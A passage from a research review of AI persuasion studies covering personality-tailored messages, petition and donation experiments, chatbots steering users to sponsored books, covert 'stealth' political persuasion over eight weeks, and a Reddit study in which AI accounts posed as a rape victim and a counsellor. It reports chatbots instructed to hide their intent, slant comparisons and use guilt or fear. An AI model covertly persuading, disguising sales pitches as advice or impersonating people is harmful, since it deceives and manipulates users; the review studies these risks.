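The clearest gains come from matching messages to a reader's psychological traits. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported four studies in which ChatGPT wrote such messages. The traits included the "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as extraversion and openness to new experience. Matched messages did better than unmatched ones in marketing, politics and health. Simchon and colleagues found a small advantage for political adverts that matched the reader's personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that such adverts kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

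These results deserve some weight because they recur across several studies and answer Teeny and Matz's objection to demographic tailoring. But much of the evidence from Matz and colleagues consists of readers' ratings of how persuasive a message was, which don't measure whether it changed their minds. In the second charity study by Caffier and colleagues, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), although tailored posts overall raised more money.

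The messages in these studies were also short and one-way. A short advert has room for only one or two appeals, so choosing the right one may matter more than in a conversation that covers twenty.

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested the idea in conversations. They gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire on five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. About half then talked with GPT-4o, which was given their answers and tried to increase their support for transgender rights by appealing to the values each person held most strongly. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had faded a week later.

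The experiment can't show whether the matching helped, because the control group had no conversation. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for indirect evidence in the transcripts. They found that people's views tended to move further when the chatbot's arguments fitted their values more closely. It is unclear which caused which, since someone who is warming to an argument may steer the chatbot towards their own values.

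Moral reframing, which also appeals to the listener's values, did poorly in the British experiments, which gives a reason to doubt that tailoring adds much. The comparison is imperfect because those chatbots had no questionnaire scores to work from. Even so, any persuasive conversation could probably have produced much of the effect that Crabtree and colleagues measured.

### Answering the person's objections

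A chatbot with no profile of Ruth still tailors its answers to what she types, and the "unpersonalised" chatbots in the British experiments did the same with their participants. The 0.43-point gain is therefore the added effect of knowing something about a person before the conversation, beyond what they reveal during it.

Some studies have attributed persuasion to this kind of tailoring without being able to test its effect. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Many people attributed this to the chatbot's ability to answer each believer's own evidence. But Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that every persuasive conversation in the experiment was personalised, so there was no untailored version for comparison.

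They describe a similar problem in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. An analysis of three experiments identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when the researchers added a group without personalisation in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference.

The British experiments found a clear advantage for conversations over single messages, but Argyle and colleagues found none, so it is unclear whether replying to people helps. The results may differ because Argyle's team tried to keep the arguments similar across their four approaches. If conversation helps mainly by letting the chatbot bring in more facts, that design would have removed much of conversation's advantage.

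Neither team tested a chatbot that sent equally long messages while ignoring what the person wrote. That comparison would separate the effect of being answered from the effect of reading more. Answering objections plausibly makes a chatbot more persuasive, but neither team measured by how much.

### Memory and manner

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations might matter more than a profile of the person, because a chatbot that remembers people could win their trust over time. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk with a Google DeepMind chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had notes from earlier conversations. Another group's had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and the summary might describe a high score for "need for cognition" as "likes mental challenges". A third group's had neither.

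People in the first two groups noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect. All three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent, more useful and closer to them as the days passed, and neither memory nor the questionnaire sped this up. In a test at the end, participants received suggestions for using a household object, some of them impossible, and the three groups accepted about the same number of impossible ones.

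After the first day, people with personalised chatbots were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to follow the advice than people in the third group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That can't fully explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had no notes yet on the first day. It already had instructions on how to personalise its answers, though, and those may have made the advice less welcome. The gap narrowed over the week, especially in the questionnaire group.

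The number of personal details people revealed did grow faster when the chatbot had notes on them, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. The difference was small, and the chatbot in the experiment was giving advice and had no hidden goal. But a chatbot that encourages people to reveal more also collects more material for persuading them later.

Yazan and colleagues tested whether making the tailoring obvious makes a message more persuasive. Their 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve the risk budget that experts had recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. One version explained its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and its introduction began "Let me explain it based on your background in". Another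 was warm, with praise and emojis. A third combined the two approaches, and a fourth used neither.

The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding only tailoring or only warmth made people's confidence in the experts fall by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale. The version with both did about as well as the plain one. These changes didn't clearly affect the final decision. With every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

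The tailored answers may have done worse because their analogies added words without adding any reason to doubt the experts. Participants may also have found it odd when a neutral-sounding chatbot mentioned their hobbies. The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, so the experiment tested whether adding personal details to a fixed message made it more persuasive. A real campaign would use what it knew about Ruth to decide which arguments to make.

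### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different comparison groups. Tailoring looks powerful when researchers compare a tailored chatbot with a human or with no conversation, but much weaker when they compare it with the same chatbot without tailoring, which is the relevant comparison here.

The data used to tailor messages also vary in usefulness. Age and political party are weak clues to what will persuade someone, and personality scores may be better. A person's own explanation of their view should be better still, but a chatbot can get that just by asking.

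The effect of tailoring may also depend on the topic, though the evidence is thin. Yazan and colleagues interpret the GPT-4 debates as showing that personalisation works on weak or moderate opinions but not on strong ones. However, the debates do not show that tailoring fails with people who hold strong views. On the topics people felt most strongly about, GPT-4 with personal data still raised the odds of agreement by an estimated 64%, but only a third of the debates covered those topics, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

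Most of these studies lasted minutes, so they could have missed an advantage that builds up slowly. Longer studies have not found one so far. Giving the AI five days of memory did little, and a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found little change after two months.

Another possible reason is message length. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by supplying more information. Without personal data, it did about as well as people. Newer models also did about as well as people in 2026, when researchers limited them to human length and speed. If tailoring helps at all, it may help most when the persuader has little space, which would also fit the results for short adverts. No experiment has tested this directly.

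### What remains of the fear

The 2026 experiments with expert persuaders give some reason to doubt that people differ greatly in what persuades them, which is an assumption behind the fear of individually tailored messages. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI clearly outperformed people in 45 of them. Its lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, as one would expect if the AI persuaded people mainly by telling them things they hadn't heard.

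Personalisation therefore explains little of how chatbots have persuaded people in these experiments. There is much stronger evidence that they persuade by delivering a lot of information quickly. Responsiveness probably contributes, because the chatbot can choose information relevant to what the person has just said, but this doesn't require prior data about them.

Nobody has yet ruled out that tailoring would have a larger effect with better data. Akbulut and colleagues told their models to use only what participants had stated and not to guess anything further. They note that emails, browsing history or calendars might produce different results. Companies that run popular assistants may hold this kind of information, along with months of conversation, but no experiment described here gave a persuader anything comparable.

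Campaigns may also tailor their messages even if the gain is small. Once a campaign has the data, adding it to a chatbot's instructions costs almost nothing, and 0.43 points might be worth having in a close vote. Tailoring can do harm even when it doesn't make the message more persuasive. If a chatbot tells pensioners that the bus tax will pay for cheaper fares and tells drivers that it will pay for new roads, neither group sees the promise made to the other, and opponents have little chance to point out the contradiction.

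## Can AI conversations change what people buy, give and choose?

AI conversations can change what people do, at least when the action takes little effort or money and they can do it straight away. In experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot made people more likely to sign a real petition, give part of a small bonus to charity, or pick the book it was promoting. But the methods that change opinions most aren't always the most effective at getting people to act. The evidence also comes from paid participants with little of their own money at stake, so it is weaker for large purchases.

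### Signing petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same experiments, with 14,779 British adults. Each participant rated their support for a real petition about a subject such as nuclear war, child poverty or the treatment of mother pigs. Most then discussed it with an AI model, for about seven minutes on average. The researchers instructed the model to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants could then sign the petition on a separate web page with their name and email address, and the researchers counted as signers only those who completed every step.

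The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Participants in the first study could also give away some of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked about the petition gave the organisation behind it 8p more on average. The control group did not discuss the cause, so some of these gains may come from spending seven minutes on it rather than from the quality of the model's arguments.

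The researchers found no clear relationship between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it collected, either across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study or across eight strategies in the second. Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue had worked best on opinions in the earlier British experiments, and it did well on opinions again. But it produced the smallest gain in signatures of the eight strategies, 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies added 23.7.

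The researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship because they had only 15 and eight versions to compare, especially as all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. Their analysis of who responded is more informative. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In the bus-tax example, a chatbot might persuade Ruth that the tax has some merit without getting her signature, and get one from her neighbour, who had always liked the idea but never acted on it. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain more from talking to its supporters than to its opponents.

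### Giving to charity

In their last experiment comparing AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Each of 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with a professional canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or a control chatbot that avoided politics, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers recruited the 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 for it. They instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

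Compared with the control group, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, though that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4p. Talking to Claude made people more likely to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

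The sums were tiny. Participants were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given them, which is easier to part with than savings. By comparison, AppcoUK's own donors had given the charity an average of about £36.50 each. The canvassers had to raise money from the same bonus, so the small stakes alone can't explain why Claude did better. But Claude might not keep its lead if people had to give up something they would miss, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that results might differ for large or regular donations.

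The effect also didn't last. When the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This hardly matters for a one-off appeal, because the charity already has the money, but it matters much more for monthly giving, where donors have many chances to cancel.

### Choosing a book

Shopping with a chatbot differs from being asked to sign a petition or give to charity, because shoppers usually want the chatbot's help. This gives the chatbot's operator an opportunity to steer them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often such steering works. Their 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between about $3 and $10, and chose one to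 receive after the experiment.

The researchers' software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others and no closer to the person's tastes. Someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else told a chatbot what they wanted to read. The chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, searched the catalogue and presented five books at a time, one of them sponsored. For some participants, it put the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. For others, the researchers told it to persuade them to choose the sponsored book. The researchers also tested this persuading chatbot with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and with an instruction to hide its intent.

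| Version | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 | −1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2 | 17.9 | About −5 |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and label | 55.5 | 35.1 | −5.0 |
| Persuading chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 | About −5 |

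Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference on its own, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, and about the same difference with all five models. The warning and label reduced the chatbot's success by 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than on the search page.

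The detection score measures how many of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored, as a percentage. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its intent. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it was promoting. Even with the warning and label, the score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the advice they were getting.

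The transcripts suggest how the chatbots promoted sponsored books. They praised these books in superlatives almost every time and wrote about 67 more words on them than on the others. Outright false claims were rare. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the descriptions of rival books and dismissing them in a flat sentence. If a reader asked for a slow, atmospheric detective story, the chatbot might spend a paragraph on why the sponsored title suits them, then describe another as "a police procedural" and a third as "well liked, though some readers find it hard going". The comparison would be distorted even if every word were true. Because the models chose their own tactics, the analysis can't prove that disparaging the rivals caused people to choose differently.

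After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign of real conviction, because people who had been talked into a book they didn't want should have been more likely to take the dollar. But in every group most people took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most participants evidently didn't care much about the book they had chosen, and people are probably easier to influence when they have no strong preference.

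The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Among people who had used a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and label. They already knew the books were sponsored, so they were probably reacting to something else in the explanation, such as learning that the experiment was about manipulation.

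Nobody in the experiment spent their own money, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Real shoppers can read reviews, and have more reason to when buying a washing machine than a book. But a real advertiser would promote books that suit the reader, which might work better than choosing books at random.

### Policy, investments and supplements

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared a model with slanted information cards, covered choices that could matter more. Each participant did one of three tasks:

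- **Policy.** They considered a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition in public places. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group. The groups were invented, but participants didn't know that until afterwards.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser, and stake a small bonus on the split they had chosen.
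- **Health.** They compared two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects or risks. They could then ask to speak to a health adviser, and give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.

The table compares the cards, the model with only a hidden goal, and the model that researchers also instructed to manipulate. The shares combine the three countries. The rows for changing sides include only people who started on the side opposed to the model or the cards.

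| Outcome | Cards (%) | Goal only (%) | Goal and manipulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: switched main fund | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: switched supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The model had its largest effect on investments, where it nearly doubled the share of people who switched their main fund. It had much less effect on real money. The small differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. More people did stake their bonus after talking to the model, but that isn't clearly a sign of harm. They were betting on their own final choice of funds, which could double the bonus or lose half of it, so the conversation may simply have made them more confident.

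On health, the model with only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the models in the other tasks, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safety rules on health made it follow its instructions rigidly. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. The result therefore doesn't show that people are generally hard to manipulate about their health. In Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

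Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only five of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their original view. Because these comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, they don't show that AI manipulates people more easily in one country than in another. The differences may reflect how readily people in each country donate or ask for advice.

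### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including guilt, exaggerated fear and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two models changed the minds of about the same share of people.

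One likely reason is that both models also made ordinary arguments for the same side. If people were persuaded mostly by those arguments, adding an appeal to guilt would make little difference. Some tactics may also put people off. Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, while those that blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to change beliefs more. Fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, so they may have offset some of the effect of the others.

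The link between tactics and success may also arise because people's responses influence which tactics a model uses. For example, a model may try guilt when someone is already refusing. The counts are also uncertain. The checking model was about 95% accurate on clear cases labelled by experts, but only 57% accurate on a harder set when compared with human raters.

Manipulation may still help in some cases. The model instructed to manipulate was clearly better at getting people to switch supplements, and in the finance task it was better at strengthening a preference people already had. The researchers didn't count tactics in those two tasks, so we can't tell which ones might have helped.

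The list of tactics also omits flat descriptions of rival products, which were among the tactics most closely linked to success in the book experiment. A shopping chatbot could therefore pass a check for all eight listed tactics, including guilt and false promises, and still steer most of its customers.

### Advertising inside chatbots

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort". By the end of August, adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with adverts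 at 89.

In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a yearly rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Actual revenue could be much lower, because that figure projects recent sales over a whole year and came after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days.

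OpenAI argues that adverts help to pay for the free version of ChatGPT and reach people who are already making a decision, such as which software to buy. To select an advert, its system searches for matches using queries based on the conversation, while a language model reads the chat and suggests adverts. Osmundson reports that this model can work out what someone wants from several messages, and that the system then auctions the advertising space (*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). A separate system writes ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

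If the separation works as OpenAI describes, the closest match in the book experiment is the neutral chatbot, which had no clear effect on people's choices, so the 61.2% figure would not apply to ChatGPT's adverts. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's adverts relate to the conversation and the sponsored books were random. There are some signs that the adverts have had limited success. Shortly before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). These complaints are anecdotal, and the growing number of advertisers suggests that many businesses at least think the adverts are worth trying.

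In the book experiment, the neutral and persuading chatbots used the same models and catalogue, and differed only in their instructions. A company could therefore make a neutral chatbot persuade users by changing only its instructions, so users have to trust a company's claim that advertisers don't influence the answers.

Some retailers run their own shopping assistants, including Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky. A retailer earns more from some products than from others, so it has a reason to favour the more profitable ones even if nobody pays for an advert. The book experiment didn't test these assistants, so it gives no evidence that they steer customers this way.

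### Agents that buy for the user

Companies are also building agents, AI systems that can act for a user as well as answer questions. A shopping agent might compare products, choose one and pay for it. OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT in 2025, and Google followed with shopping tools for retailers in 2026. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of Americans bought something with some help from AI in December 2025, though it doesn't show how many let an agent make the choice. They also cite an industry forecast that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of American retail sales by 2030, but forecasts of this kind are often wrong.

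AI agents that shop for people could make it unnecessary to persuade the buyer. In the book experiment, a reader saw five titles and could ignore the chatbot's advice. If Ruth asks an agent to buy her a kettle, she may see only the kettle that arrives. A seller who can influence the agent doesn't have to change Ruth's mind, and she has no product descriptions to compare for signs of bias. None of the experiments described here tested this, so we don't know how often it would work.

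An agent could also make people harder to exploit. It could compare hundreds of offers without getting tired, spot a misleading claim and ignore a countdown clock that would hurry a human shopper. Whether Ruth benefits depends largely on whether the agent's instructions put her interests ahead of the seller's.

### When steering becomes exploitation

Trying to influence a purchase isn't wrong in itself. When the influence is open, as with a clearly marked advert or an enthusiastic shop assistant, the customer can allow for it. Influence becomes manipulation when it weakens the customer's ability to judge, for example by passing off a sales pitch as impartial advice. Exploitation goes further, and usually means taking unfair advantage of someone, often by using their trust, need or weakness for one's own gain.

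The book chatbot that tried to persuade people manipulated them, at least when there was no label. They asked which book would suit them, and it gave them a slanted comparison for reasons that had nothing to do with their tastes. The label disclosed that some books were sponsored, but the comparison was just as slanted. It is more debatable whether the chatbot also exploited people, because it used their trust, but at worst they ended up with a slightly less suitable book.

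Suppose Ruth tells a shopping chatbot that she can't follow conversations at family dinners and is ashamed of it. If a £1,500 hearing aid handles background noise better than a £600 one, recommending it may be good advice, even if the shop makes more money from it. But suppose the cheaper one would suit her just as well, and the chatbot dismisses it in half a sentence, doesn't mention the shop's commission, and brings up her shame whenever she hesitates. The chatbot is then exploiting her, even if she is happy with the hearing aid, because it is using something she confided to make her spend £900 more than she needed to.

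One practical test is whether people would stand by their choice if they knew how the seller had influenced it. The debriefing in the book experiment came close to this test, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The test has limits because people don't like to admit they were fooled, and buyers who have already paid may find it easier to defend the purchase than to return it.

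The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar because, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, it bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. Pressing a pensioner into spending hundreds of pounds she can't afford might qualify, but selling someone one unsuitable $7 book almost certainly would not. A chatbot that costs each of several million customers a dollar or two is harder to classify. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, but a customer who has lost a dollar may never notice and has little reason to complain.

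## How much of the effect survives in ordinary use?

Most of the effect disappears when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, because they rarely talk about the subject someone wants to persuade them on. In the best test so far, eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions roughly a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation. More of the effect probably survives when people ask for political arguments or advice. They seldom did so in 2026, though conversations about elections became much more common around the American midterms.

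### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the topic and the participants had to discuss it. A company that wanted to influence its chatbot's users couldn't rely on them to discuss the topic it had in mind. It could try stealth persuasion instead, in which a chatbot slips arguments for one side into conversations about other things without saying so.

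Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In the summer of 2026, they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot the researchers had built. It resembled popular chatbots, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences.

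Participants spent four weeks getting used to an AI system, and received small payments for using it on tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot during the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral topic |
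| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view when it could | Neutral topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the person's view |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers expected persuasion to be easier on this topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. They gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a related subject and then add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. Someone asking how to budget after losing a job might get ordinary advice, followed by a remark that a basic income would make it easier to get by between jobs.

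After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who had used the ordinary chatbot. The margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. A single open conversation moved people's views 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point.

The researchers also treated one survey question, about whether to pay every adult $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Stealth persuasion moved 1% of the votes, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation moved 21%.

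The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some people in the stealth group had last read about basic income weeks earlier. But if the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's had in the British experiments, it would still be about four times as large as the stealth effect after a month.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

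Velez and colleagues explain the gap with the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 account, in which a message can change someone's mind only if the person receives it and then accepts it. Survey experiments guarantee that people receive the message, so they measure only how readily people accept it.

In ordinary use, most people saw little or none of the persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, although the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and put suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject. The researchers estimate that reaching the other 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

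The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on other political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. About half of the stealth group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. Assuming that the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the researchers divided the average effect by that share, which gives 0.068 standard deviations among the people who had such a conversation. If rarity were the whole explanation, this would match the 0.36 among people who had the open conversation, but it is only about a fifth as large. Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the stealth effect, so most of the gap comes from the weaker effect of the chatbot's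 arguments on the people who encountered them.

The message was also very short, with a median of 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. AI's advantage over human persuaders depends on writing a lot quickly, so a chatbot that can add only a sentence or two loses most of what makes it persuasive. It also can't answer an objection that the user never raises, and someone who wanted help with a budget has little reason to argue about government policy.

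More frequent remarks didn't produce a larger effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third averaged 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded. This is a weak test of repetition, because even two such conversations in eight weeks is very few.

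Some of the effect may have worn off before the final survey. About a quarter of the people who completed the survey had been in a conversation that offered an opening to mention basic income within the previous 24 hours. Among those in this group who received the message, the effect was about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. The researchers chose this comparison after the experiment, and people who discussed money that day may differ from the rest.

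An earlier test on the same platform shows that secrecy alone doesn't prevent persuasion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and after nine weeks there was no clear effect. The chatbot hid its aim in this test too, but it slanted the topic people had come to discuss.

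A company would have trouble steering conversations about recipes towards immigration, but it wouldn't need to if users asked about immigration themselves.

### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that covertly tries to persuade its users could drive some of them away.

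The deterrent looks weak at this dose, though. Willingness to continue fell by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Trust in the chatbot didn't clearly fall, and people sent about as many messages as before. But the message count is poor evidence of whether they would have left, because the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

Arguing harder would raise the risk that users notice. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a neutral one. The researchers also took 437 messages that had drawn a stealth argument and had a model write an openly persuasive reply to each. Software that predicts which answers people will like scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs. A company therefore has to choose between remarks that have little effect and arguments that users will notice and probably dislike.

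### Limits in both directions

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking, and the news stories and suggested topics steered them towards the economy. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to a basic income, so people had less reason to reject the argument out of party loyalty. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

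Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't use post-training to make the models more persuasive or give them biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only about a month. They also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

The experiment covered only one policy, while a real company might slant answers to the left or right on every subject. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would also give outside observers more chances to detect it. They had planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the experiment ended to see whether the effects lasted, but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small.

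### When people ask for the argument

A covert test on Reddit found much stronger persuasion outside the laboratory. In the discussion group r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts, according to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

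For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply, and an account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. In one version, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In another, the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

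Replies written with the personal information earned a delta 18% of the time and replies without it 17%, so tailoring again added little or nothing. Replies from the model trained on successful comments earned one 9% of the time, and human comments about 3%. The version with personal information did better than about 99% of regular commenters.

These figures probably exaggerate the AI's advantage. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, while the AI posted only its best draft. The researchers also excluded posts that had since disappeared, more than half of the total. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this would have raised the success rate. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though that count includes comments the researchers left out of their analysis. People also award deltas publicly,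 in a group that values open-mindedness, and nobody asked them a month later what they thought.

The results also cannot show how much of the success came from honest argument. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A reader who changed their mind because of a supposed victim's experience was responding to false evidence, and so was manipulated under any of the definitions discussed earlier.

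The people in the experiment hadn't agreed to take part, and the group's rules banned AI comments. The researchers argued that they couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed it, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask beforehand.

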